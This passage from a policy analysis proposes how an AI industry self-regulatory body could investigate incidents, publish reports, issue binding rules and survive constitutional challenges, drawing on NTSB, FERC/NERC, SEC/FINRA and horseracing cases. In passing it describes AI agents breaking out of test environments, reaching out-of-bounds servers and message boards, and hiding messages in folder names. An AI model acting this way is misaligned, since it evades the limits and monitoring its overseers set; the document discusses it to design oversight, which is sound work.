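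As parties, the companies help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, they check the factual reports for accuracy, and the reports then go into a public file called the docket, along with any findings the parties propose. The board members deliberate in public, but neither the companies nor the victims' families can speak to them during the meeting.

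According to NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), a summary appears online shortly after the board members vote, and the full report follows several weeks later with any statements from individual members. The board can issue a recommendation at any time, even before the vote. According to the rule on FindLaw, a party that disagrees with the result can petition for a change, but only with new evidence or by showing that the findings are wrong.

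Anyone who doubts the board's explanation can use the facts in the docket to argue for another. An AI body should also publish the facts separately from its analysis, because its explanations will often be less certain than those for a broken engine part. For example, the time an agent entered a server would go in the docket, and the claim that it did so because its task was impossible would go in the analysis.

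The phrase "probable cause" encourages readers to remember one cause and forget the rest. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, the review that warned about the parties' influence, also recommended "a more expansive statement of causation". An AI incident report could state a finding for each of the four questions in the table above.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the government body that the Trump administration later abolished, published its best-known report on the 2023 email theft. Hackers with links to the Chinese government had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) has one chapter of facts and another of findings and recommendations but, unlike an NTSB report, no separate statement of probable cause.

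The Board lists the causes among its findings, as a series of things that Microsoft could have done differently. The hackers forged their login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the procedure played a part in a large outage. It had not finished an automatic replacement system or set up an alert for old keys. The Board concluded that if Microsoft had done any of these things, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. A separate error let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, also open business and government accounts. Without that error, the hackers could not have used the key to read the State Department's mail.

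The Board blamed decisions that gave security too little priority. To support this, it asked other large cloud providers how they protected their keys and tokens. At least one major provider already used each of the protections that the Board recommended for login systems, so Microsoft could hardly have argued that they were impractical. Comparing companies in this way is probably the most useful method for an AI body to copy. The body could require every member to explain how it would have handled the same test or alert.

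The report's broadest conclusion, that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate", is harder to assess. Some of the seven reasons the Board gives are errors that let the hackers in, but others could not have caused the intrusion. One is Microsoft's slowness to correct a blog post, and another is a later break-in by different hackers, which the Board had not investigated. These reasons may be good evidence about the company's culture, but a separate statement of cause would have left them out. Many footnotes also give the source only as "Anonymized", so readers can't tell whose word the Board relied on.

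The Board admitted that nobody knew how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and told the Board in November, but it corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Until then, its customers believed that Microsoft had found the cause, and they lacked the facts to judge their own risk.

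An AI body could prevent members from announcing false explanations by adopting the NTSB's rule that parties may not speculate in public about the cause while an investigation is open. Members should still be able to warn their customers of a danger. If a member announced a false explanation anyway, the body should correct it immediately.

### Publishing in stages

The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to review the Microsoft case. A member of an AI body might release several new models in either period, so the other members can't wait for a final report. METR has suggested publishing narrower early findings while a full investigation continues.

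The body would first publish an urgent notice, within days of opening a case. The notice would describe the danger and what to check, and state that the cause was still unknown. In the example, the body might ask members to check whether their agents can read stored passwords. The notice should be short and leave out anything an attacker could use. If the danger turned out to be less serious, the body would withdraw the notice as publicly as it had issued it.

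A factual report could follow after about 60 days. It would contain the timeline and a list of the records that investigators asked for, received, failed to get or could not trust. Before publication, the company would have ten working days to point out errors and mark confidential passages. It would have to send evidence of any error, such as a misread time stamp or a mix-up between two models. The chief investigator would decide whether to change the text, and the company could not delay publication by refusing to agree.

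The body should publish the company's comments and the investigator's replies next to the report, with the same redactions. METR had no such procedure with OpenAI. METR disclosed that it had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback beyond the redactions, but readers can't tell which passages it softened.

Redactions need categories that the body fixes in advance:

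| Category | What the body may remove | What the report still has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Details of a training method | How training seems to have affected the behaviour |
| Dangerous technical detail | Working attack code | The type of weakness and whether a fix exists |
| Personal data | Names and private messages | How many people the incident affected, and how |
| Classified material | The name of a secret system | That agents entered a government system, if the agency agrees |
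| Confidential witnesses | An engineer's identity | What staff knew and when |

Each redaction would be labelled with its category. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit would not be valid categories. The investigator would also state whether the redacted material mattered to the conclusions, as METR did.

Sometimes an incident can't be fully explained without revealing a trade secret. METR notes that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack, which might have helped readers understand why the agents behaved as they did. The NTSB can publish confidential commercial information when it needs the information to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. It first lets the company comment and gives at least ten days' notice. An AI body would need the same power in its statute. The notice period would give the company time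 to appeal to the supervisor.

The final report, perhaps six months after the incident, would add the analysis, causes and recommendations. Each finding should have a confidence level with a fixed meaning:

- **Established:** independent records agree, and the agent could not have altered at least one of them.
- **Probable:** the evidence supports this explanation better than any other that investigators examined.
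- **Possible:** the explanation fits the evidence, but so does at least one other.
- **Not determined:** the evidence does not favour any explanation.

In the example, the break-in would count as "established" if the supplier's records confirmed it. The effect of the impossible task might count as "probable" after the replay. A company should not be able to have a finding removed because it is only probable. How Microsoft's key was stolen would be labelled "not determined", which would have warned customers that the weakness might still be open.

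The independent governors would vote on the causes. Any governor or the chief investigator could publish a dissent. If the governors changed a cause the staff had proposed, the report should include both versions. Otherwise, governors who wanted to spare a member could quietly replace a finding about management with one about a technical setting. After publication, the body should reopen the case if someone produced new evidence or showed that a finding was wrong.

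### Full publication or circulation among members

Members could learn from a report that the public never sees, which is how the American nuclear industry shares its operating experience. A closed report can contain more technical detail, and it can go out sooner because nobody has to remove outside suppliers' trade secrets or check how each sentence might affect a share price. Engineers may also speak more freely if their mistakes won't be made public. These advantages are greatest for near misses, which have harmed nobody and which the body may hear about only if someone volunteers the information.

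Many of those who need the findings would not be members. A hospital that uses an agent, a small firm that tests one or a company that runs an open-weight model could make the same mistake. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. They expect its findings to help developers improve their designs, policymakers write better rules and the public learn about AI safety. A report shared only with members would help only the developers that belonged to the body.

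Publication also lets outsiders check the investigators' work, which matters more for a body funded by its members than for a government board. If the AI body blamed a contractor's setting and ignored its largest member's decision to continue a test, the other members might have no reason to object.

The main worry about publication is that companies will stop cooperating. The Microsoft case is some evidence against this. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel testimony, and its earlier reports were public, yet it thanked Microsoft for "full cooperation" before criticising the company harshly. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, so it had reasons to cooperate that another company might lack. But members of the AI body would have a legal duty to answer.

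Full publication should therefore be the default for serious incidents. Details that would help an attacker could go in a confidential technical annex for members, which the body would publish once the danger had passed. It could set a deadline in advance, such as 90 days, and the supervisor would have to approve any extension. For near misses, a public summary without names would usually be enough, as long as the supervisor could read the full report.

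### Signs of a weak report

Some weaknesses are visible even to a reader who has no access to the evidence:

- The report does not say which records the investigators asked for and failed to get.
- The company chose the questions or the dates, and the report leaves this out or mentions it only in a footnote.
- The company could edit the conclusions, or the investigators changed them at its request without recording the changes.
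- Passages are missing without a stated category, or nobody says whether they mattered.
- The explanation ends with the model or a single setting, and no manager's decision appears in it.
- The report gives a cause but does not mention any alternatives that investigators rejected.
- It gives a percentage from a replay without the number of runs, or leaves out replays that found no effect.
- Every finding has the same degree of certainty.
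- The company's repairs count as successful although nobody outside the company has tested them.

A report can have one of these faults and still be useful. METR's report had a narrow scope that OpenAI had agreed to, but METR stated most of its limits, so readers could judge how far to trust it. It is more serious when investigators leave out a report's limits, because the report then seems complete, and other members might copy the repair and assume they are safe.

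## Turning findings into guidance that members must follow

A company can read a good report about a rival's incident and change nothing. To make it act, the AI body could issue anything from a warning to a direct order, depending on how certain the investigators are and how soon the same thing could happen elsewhere.

### Five instruments

The table lists the instruments from weakest to strongest, with approvals that fit the design in the earlier sections.

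| Instrument | Who approves it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, such as the urgent notice early in a case | The chief investigator | No penalty, but a member that later has the same incident can't claim it didn't know |
| Recommendation that requires a written response | The chief investigator, or the independent governors if the remedy is costly | The member may decline with reasons, but the body can fine it for a missing or false answer |
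| Interpretation of an existing rule | The board, which files it with the supervisor if it sets a new standard | The same sanctions as for breaking the rule itself |
| New rule | The board, then the supervisor | A corrective plan, fines or suspension |
| Order to one company | The independent governors for tests and internal use, the supervisor for a released model | Daily fines and suspension of the activity |

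The closest thing to an alert today is the information that Frontier Model Forum members share, and recipients don't have to act on it. Requiring members to respond would put more pressure on them without dictating the remedy. Each member would have, say, ten working days to state what it had changed, what it would change and by when, or why the danger did not apply to its systems. GovAI recommends that developers also have to plan how to fix their own failures, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the plans.

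An order is the strongest instrument because it takes effect at once and tells a named company what to do. As with investigations, industry governors should have no say in it, and it should expire after about 30 days unless the supervisor extends it.

### When guidance counts as a rule

Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, a financial SRO must file every proposed rule change with the SEC. The change takes effect only if the SEC approves it or the statute exempts it from approval. SEC Rule 19b-4 makes it difficult for an SRO to avoid this process by calling its rules "guidance".

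The SEC (2014) defines a "stated policy, practice, or interpretation" to include any statement to the general membership that sets or changes a standard, limit or guideline on members' obligations or on the meaning of an existing rule. Such a statement counts as a rule change unless an existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies it or it concerns only the SRO's own administration. An unpublished interpretation can also count if the board has approved it and no existing rule implies it.

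Suppose that the AI body already had a rule that members must keep agents under test off the internet. After the Hugging Face breach, it might want to publish these statements:

- **"An internal service that can reach the internet counts as internet access."** The existing rule fairly implies this, so the body could publish it without filing anything.
- **"Members must check the isolation of each test environment every day."** This sets a new standard for applying the existing rule. The body would have to file it, but could argue that it is an interpretation and should take effect at once.
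- **"No test may involve more than 1,000 agents."** Nothing in the existing rule implies this limit, so it would need the supervisor's approval first.

The middle case is debatable, so a member facing a fine would contest it. If the body had based the fine on an unfiled statement that was really a new rule, the member would probably win on appeal. An alert that required members to shut down a service within 48 hours would have the same weakness, so the body should use alerts to describe dangers and issue commands through other instruments.

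Recommendations raise a similar problem because requiring members to answer them imposes an obligation. The body could solve this by getting approval for a standing rule that members must respond to any recommendation within ten working days. It could then issue recommendations without filing each one, as long as members remained free to decline them.

### The fastest and slowest routes

Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC has 15 days after the SRO posts a proposal on its website to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the SEC misses that deadline, the website posting counts as publication.

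The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the proposal, disapprove it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this period by another 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the proposal counts as approved. Legislators drafting an AI statute should be wary of copying that provision, because a rule could then bind companies without any government decision.

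The SEC normally cannot approve a proposal in the first 30 days, which leaves time for the public to comment. The comment period is generally 21 days, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*.

Some changes take effect as soon as the SRO files them, including interpretations of existing rules and changes to fees. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of filing and must then open proceedings on it. A change can also avoid prior approval if it does not significantly affect investors or the public interest, or significantly burden competition. The SRO must normally give five business days' notice before filing it, and the change becomes operative 30 days after filing. In an emergency, the SEC can put a rule into effect immediately and have the SRO file it afterwards.

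If an AI statute copied these deadlines, the routes might look like this, counting from the day the AI body learned of an incident. The dates for finishing a draft are assumptions.

| Route | Draft ready | Steps after that | Binding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rule | Day 5 | The supervisor puts it into effect the same day | Day 5 |
| Interpretation | Day 10 | It takes effect on filing | Day 10 |
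| Minor change | Day 10 | 7 days' notice and a 30-day delay | Day 47 |
| New rule, fast | Day 90 | 15 days to publication and 30 to approval | Day 135 |
| New rule, slow | Day 270 | 15 days to publication and 240 to approval | Day 525 |

The slow case assumes the body waits six months for the final report and takes three more to draft the rule. The process would end more than 17 months after the incident came to light, and the body might then have to give members time to comply.

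A serious danger would justify an emergency rule, followed by a permanent one once the investigators had established the cause. The supervisor should give the emergency rule an expiry date so that it does not become permanent by neglect.

Thomas expects updates to test benchmarks to take the fast route, which makes sense if the body is replacing a leaked test question. But a new pass mark could decide whether a dangerous model reaches the public, so the supervisor should not treat it as a minor change.

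The SEC's *Commission Guidance and Amendment to the Rules* (2008) reports that when the SEC proposed in 2001 to let more trading rules take effect on filing, some commenters feared it would hesitate to cancel a rule already in force. An AI supervisor might hesitate too if members had already rebuilt their test systems to comply. Immediate effect therefore suits changes that are easy to reverse.

In 2024 the SEC received 1,719 proposals from 36 self-regulatory organizations and estimated that only 137 were novel or complex. Most rules based on AI incidents would probably be novel, so the AI body should expect its proposals to take longer to review than an exchange's fee changes. The SEC rarely rejects proposals outright. Its statement gives inconsistent counts of disapproved proposals, 5 and 20, but even 20 is only about 1% of the total. Its counts of withdrawn proposals, 274 and 590, are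 much higher and may include some that the SEC would have rejected.

### From the Texas blackouts to a binding standard

The electricity industry offers a complete example of an inquiry that led to binding rules. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas and the south-central United States. The Texas grid operator ordered rolling blackouts to prevent a collapse, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, according to Sidley's *FERC Approves New Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2023).

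The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated the February 2021 freeze with NERC, the SRO it supervises, and NERC's regional bodies. NERC says a team of nearly 50 experts produced the report in nine months. Freezing equipment and fuel problems together caused about three-quarters of the plant failures, according to FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). Protecting four types of component could have reduced the outages on the Texas grid by 67%.

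The report also found that 81% of the freeze-related failures occurred at temperatures above the plants' stated design limits, in weather the plants were supposed to withstand. A standard that relied on the owners' claims about their plants would not have revealed the problem.

The path to a settled standard took several attempts:

- **16 February 2021:** FERC and NERC announced the inquiry while people were still without power.
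- **23 September 2021:** Staff presented preliminary findings.
- **16 November 2021:** The final report made 28 recommendations.
- **28 October 2022:** NERC filed new standards, including EOP-012-1, on protecting power plants from freezing.
- **16 February 2023:** FERC approved them but ordered changes to EOP-012-1.
- **June 2024:** FERC approved a second version and ordered more changes.
- **10 April 2025:** NERC filed a third version, EOP-012-3.
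- **18 September 2025:** FERC approved it, and it took effect on 1 October.

NERC was already working on an earlier cold-weather standard when the storm hit. FERC approved that standard in August 2021, three months before the November 2021 report, although JD Supra presents it as a response to the report. The standard took effect in April 2023 and required plant owners to have cold-weather plans. According to S&P Global (2021), the report went much further, calling for owners to protect vulnerable components, retrofit existing plants and write corrective plans after failures.

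The first version of EOP-012 had serious gaps. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* (2023) lists FERC's concerns, including ambiguous wording, a lack of objective measures and deadlines, and indefinite periods for compliance. NERC had also proposed that the standard take effect 60 months after approval, according to S&P Global (2023). FERC told NERC to shorten the delay and submit revisions within 12 months.

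Another problem was that plant owners could declare that a "constraint" prevented them from protecting their equipment. FERC first asked for criteria that an auditor could check. In 2024 it required NERC to evaluate every declaration, so that owners could not use one to escape a mandatory rule. FERC also wanted a clearer definition of a constraint and shorter deadlines (Achey, 2025).

More than four and a half years passed between the start of the inquiry and the day the third version took effect. The supervisor's first approval took only 111 days. NERC took more than 11 months after the final report to file the first version, and correcting it took over two and a half years. Deadlines for the supervisor alone would have saved little time, so the AI body would also need deadlines for its own drafting.

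Thomas suggests a way to enforce recommendations. He notes that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. He would let the AI supervisor ask the industry body for a rule by a statutory deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. This might have helped in Texas, where a similar freeze ten years earlier had led to recommendations that "were not acted on", as FERC's chairman put it in Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*.

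### NERC's three alert levels

NERC does not have to wait for a standard before it contacts power companies. It can send them an alert at one of three levels:

1. An industry advisory gives information, and recipients need not respond.
2. A recommendation to industry proposes specific actions, and recipients must report what they have done.
3. An essential action proposes steps that NERC considers essential to the reliability of the grid. NERC's board must approve it, and recipients must report back.

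Even at the highest alert level, a company has to respond but does not have to take the steps in the alert, because an alert is not a reliability standard. NERC issued its first essential-action alert, on preparing for extreme cold, in May 2023. It covered part of the period when NERC was rewriting EOP-012.

An AI body could copy the three levels almost unchanged. The answers would show which members were still exposed. If eleven of twelve members had closed a dangerous route to the internet within a week, the twelfth would find it hard to argue that this was impossible. The body could then issue an order to that company instead of writing a new rule for everyone.

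### Recommendations and peer pressure

The NTSB's record shows that advice alone can achieve a lot. The board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have acted favourably on about 80% of them. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

In the percentage, a revised checklist counts as much as a new safety system for every train in the country. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for technology that could stop trains automatically. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. Recipients may resist advice the longest when it would save the most lives.

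Roll Call reports that a senator asked Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, whether Congress should make the recommendations on the 2025 collision near Washington a statutory requirement. She said yes, and that Congress could simply require the organisations concerned to adopt them. An SRO with a cooperative supervisor could require its members to adopt recommendations without a new act of Congress for each accident.

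American nuclear operators put stronger pressure on one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO inspects and grades each plant about every two years, and checks whether the plant has acted on lessons from incidents elsewhere. Chief executives learn the grades in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

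INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so there is no public adoption rate to compare with the NTSB's. The average American reactor ran at about 56% of its capacity in 1980 and has run at around 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but so did the government regulator and commercial pressure. Greater reliability also doesn't necessarily mean that a plant is safer.

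Peer pressure also failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The threat from a government regulator seems to have made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

AI developers would probably respond less to such pressure. In the 1980s most nuclear utilities had local monopolies, and an accident at one plant could have closed the others. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so some might gain from a rival's incident. Insurance may not help much either. Thomas observes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that cyber insurers have struggled with data that is secret and quickly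 outdated.

Confidential grades could still help an AI body. A chief executive who has to explain a poor grade to eleven rivals may fix a problem before it leads to a violation.

### A sample rule

Suppose that investigators had examined the alarm of 27 June at OpenAI, after which a test continued on the advice of on-call staff. Suppose also that they had established that nobody outside the test had to approve this decision, and that nobody had to look for earlier reports of similar behaviour. The body could turn those findings into the following rule:

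1. After an agent crosses a boundary, a member may continue the run only when an independent person has decided that it is safe.
2. The rule covers all training, testing and internal use in which agents can execute commands.
3. An agent crosses a boundary when it reaches a system, a network or another agent that the written limits of the run put out of bounds. A credible alarm or staff report is enough to trigger the rule.
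4. The member must pause every agent in the run within one hour of the alarm or report.
5. Only a safety officer who does not report to the team behind the run may restart it. The officer must first identify and close the route the agent used, read every report of a boundary crossing at the company from the previous 90 days, and sign a dated decision.
6. If a pause would itself be dangerous, the member may ask the AI body's duty officer for an exception of up to 72 hours. The exception begins only when the body grants it.
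7. The member must keep the alarm, the time of the pause and the signed decision for two years.
8. The board must review the time limits and the definition of a boundary within 18 months. If it does not, the supervisor may change them.

On 27 June, this rule would have stopped the run within an hour. The officer's search would have gone back to late March, so it would have found the 26 May sighting of the message board if somebody had filed a report. The officer would have had to read any warnings before deciding whether to restart the test, but might still have restarted it too early.

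False alarms would be the main drawback. If 2% of a company's 500 weekly runs set off a false alarm, it would pause ten runs a week unnecessarily. A pause of a few hours would be tolerable for most tests but could be expensive for a large training run. The company would then have a reason to make its alarms less sensitive, so inspectors should also check their settings.

### Compliance checks and sanctions

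Members would send the body a monthly list of alarms, pauses and restarts. Power companies already do something similar, submitting regular data on three of the cold-weather standard's requirements through an online system (Sikes, 2025, *Periodic Data Submittals for EOP-012-3*).

An inspector would then compare a random sample of alarms with the original logs. If a member failed to pause after one alarm in ten, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one failure. The sample would not catch alarms that the member had left off the list, so the inspector could also look for forbidden connections in the network logs and check that each one had led to an alarm.

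Unannounced drills would test whether the procedure works at night or just before a launch. The inspector would arrange a harmless boundary crossing and time the response. The body should tell only one or two people at the company beforehand, because staff who expected a drill might perform better than usual.

The body should also publish the likely sanctions in advance. NERC's standards come with "violation risk factors" and "violation severity levels", which FERC approved together with the text in FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). The risk factor reflects how much harm a violation could do, and the severity level reflects how far the company fell short. For the sample rule, the scale might be:

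| Violation | Normal response |
|---|---|
| The member paused the run up to two hours late | A written correction and another drill |
| The officer restarted the run without reading earlier reports | A corrective plan, monthly inspections and a fixed fine |
| The member did not pause, or restarted without the officer's decision | A fine of 5% of daily revenue for each day, and a stop to that type of test |
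| Someone switched off the alarm or falsified its records | Suspension of the responsible officer's licence, and referral to the supervisor, which could suspend released models |

Thomas wants disputes to go first through a process meant to settle them and repair the problem, with formal hearings held only rarely. That suits the cases in the top half of the table, but falsified records should always lead to a hearing, because a private settlement could keep other members from learning that their monitoring might have the same weakness.

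The body might also go easy on its members. Thomas would give it a statutory duty to enforce its rules, and would let the supervisor punish the body for neglecting that duty or act against a member directly. He also mentions complaints that FINRA has a conflict of interest when it spends the fines it collects. An AI statute could avoid this by sending the money to the Treasury or to a fund for people harmed by incidents.

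### Narrow rules, vague rules and rules that suit the largest companies

Because an investigation examines one failure in detail, the rule that follows can easily be too narrow. If the body had responded to the Hugging Face breach by requiring members to monitor folder names, where the agents had hidden their messages, agents could have used file sizes or error messages instead. The sample rule covers any contact that the limits of the run forbid, whatever the channel.

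A rule can also be so broad that nobody can break it. If the body had told members only to "respond appropriately" to alarms, OpenAI's on-call staff could have said they did so on 27 June. FERC raised similar objections to the first version of EOP-012. To avoid this problem, the sample rule combines a broad duty with a few facts that an inspector can check, such as the hour the agents stopped and who restarted them.

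Exceptions can make a precise rule vague again. In a separate set of cybersecurity standards, NERC proposed replacing "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025), FERC worried that companies would then grant themselves exceptions without reporting them. The sample rule bars members from granting themselves exceptions for the same reason.

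Large companies could also shape a rule to suit themselves. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among small brokerages, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power and compliance adds little to that. This argument is less convincing for a startup that hasn't raised that much. If the independent safety officer and a night shift cost $1 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.0025% for one with $40 billion. The body could let small members share an officer or hire one from outside.

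Besides adding costs, a requirement could limit competition. A large developer could propose one that its own systems already meet, such as running every test in a data centre the member owns. SROs in finance have to describe a proposal's effect on competition when they file it with the SEC. The AI body could also state how many members already comply, what the others would have to spend, and whether a cheaper method would give the same protection. Startups that are not yet members should be able to comment.

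Even a fair rule will become outdated. The pause in the sample rule is written for agents that work in separate runs. If a future company has thousands of agents that work continuously and share tasks, "every agent in the run" could mean all of its agents or almost none. The review after 18 months would give the board a reason to redefine the term before a member exploited it.

Similarly, FERC requires NERC to report every two years on whether the cold-weather standard works, whether regional bodies apply it consistently and whether it needs changes, according to FERC's *Reliability Standard Updates* (2025). The cybersecurity proposal shows how rules can adapt to new technology. It aims to replace prescriptive controls with criteria based on objectives, so that companies can choose protections that fit their own systems, according to POWER (2025).

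The sample rule stays in force until the supervisor approves its repeal, even if the review is late. Letting every rule expire on a fixed date would be simpler, but members could then get rid of an unwelcome rule by failing to renew it. Under section 19(b), an SRO must file a deletion from its rules just as it files an addition, and automatic expiry would let the industry avoid that filing.

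## Constitutional limits and the statute the body would need

A member fined for breaking a rule could argue that Congress had no right to let a private organisation fine anyone. Opponents of FINRA and of the private body that regulates American horseracing have made this argument in court for years, with mixed results. The objections differ for each power (making rules, investigating, publishing and punishing), so an AI body might lose one and keep the others.

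### From coal to racehorses

The private nondelegation doctrine began with two Supreme Court cases about the coal industry. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree with the miners' representatives on working hours, and their agreement then bound every other producer. The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it let companies regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers only propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

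The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate a charge on telephone companies. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) lists the reasons the company passed. The commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could review its work afresh, and the company's figures had no effect until the commission accepted them. The Court said the company was "just doing arithmetic", whereas an AI investigator would do much more.

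Duncan's own case is a closer precedent. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) lets a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modelled it on the statute behind FINRA but left out the supervising agency's power to change the rules. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in November 2022 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The next month, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the Authority's rules.

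The appeals courts still disagree about enforcement. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the whole act because the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The FTC can review any sanction afresh, and the court thought the FTC could also restrain the Authority's investigators by writing rules for them.

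On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit disagreed and struck down the Authority's powers to investigate, issue subpoenas, search, fine and sue. Duncan reasons that these are executive powers and that the FTC cannot stop the Authority from using them. The FTC's review of a fine comes too late to supervise the search that led to it, and a person who settles may never reach the FTC. He also rejects the idea that the FTC could fix this with a new rule, because an agency cannot change the division of labour Congress wrote into the statute.

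The dispute was heading to the Supreme Court in July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so the Authority kept its powers in that circuit, except in Louisiana. The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024, but the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider, and it had not yet done so. Oklahoma and other states had asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the Authority intended to appeal its loss.

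### Alpine's case against FINRA

FINRA has fared better so far. It tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure after finding that the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times. The D.C. Circuit blocked the expulsion in 2024 because it would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the majority did not decide whether FINRA's officials must be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

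Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The Justice Department had called it an "especially poor vehicle" at that stage, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). On 23 April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole complaint, holding that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", in the words of AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned to appeal. FINRA has changed its rules so that a fast expulsion has to wait for the SEC.

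### Making rules

Rulemaking would be the AI body's easiest power to defend. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accepted the Authority's rulemaking once the FTC could rewrite the rules. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the AI supervisor can edit a rule, to stop a politicised agency from taking over the drafting. Those limits should be constitutional if the supervisor can still edit rules on every subject the body may regulate. Duncan rejected Texas's argument that the FTC's editing power was too narrow, because the FTC can change a rule to further any of the act's purposes.

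Rules that take effect because the supervisor missed a deadline would be harder to defend, since no official would have decided anything. An interpretation that takes effect on filing is less risky if the supervisor can suspend it the same day.

The *Carter Coal* objection to companies regulating their competitors also arises under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. HISA survived it partly because people with a financial interest in the horses cannot sit on the Authority's board. An AI body's industry governors would work for the companies that the rules affect, so its defence would have to rest on the independent majority, the supervisor's final say, and keeping industry governors away from individual cases.

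### Investigating

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning threatens several features of the investigator described in earlier sections. A court that followed it would probably strike down the rule that the supervisor can order the chief investigator to open a case but not to stop one, and the rule that demands to members take effect at once.

To satisfy such a court, the supervisor would need the power to stop, narrow or take over any investigation. The body would send each demand to the supervisor first, and the supervisor would have 24 hours to block or change it. These powers have to be in the statute, because Duncan would not let an agency add them later. The delay is tolerable if members have a standing duty to preserve their records after an incident. The bigger problem is that a president's appointee could end an investigation of a favoured company. The statute could at least make the supervisor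 publish its reasons.

Duncan contrasts the FTC's position with that of the SEC, which can investigate and sue brokers itself, withdraw FINRA's authority and remove FINRA's board members for cause. He gives no opinion on whether this makes FINRA constitutional, but these powers are a useful guide for drafting the statute. Thomas's design includes most of them, since his supervisor could enforce the rules directly. But only the board could remove its own members, as at the Authority, and Duncan counts this against HISA.

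The AI supervisor should be able to remove a governor for wilfully breaking the law or refusing to enforce the rules. The statute could state that an unwelcome finding is not grounds for removal.

### Testimony and searches

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. It doesn't protect companies, so a developer could not use it to withhold logs. It also restrains only the government, which is why FINRA can bar a broker who stays silent. In *D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation* (2002), a federal appeals court allowed FINRA's predecessor, NASD, to demand testimony from brokers under criminal investigation because NASD was acting independently of the prosecutors. But in 2006 the SEC set aside NASD's bar on the banker Frank Quattrone because NASD had not properly examined whether it was acting jointly with the government.

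An AI body would probably work more closely with the government than FINRA does. It would share files with its supervisor and coordinate with the FBI after a cyberattack. When it used its supervisor's subpoena power, the government would be compelling the answer, so the witness could refuse to incriminate themselves.

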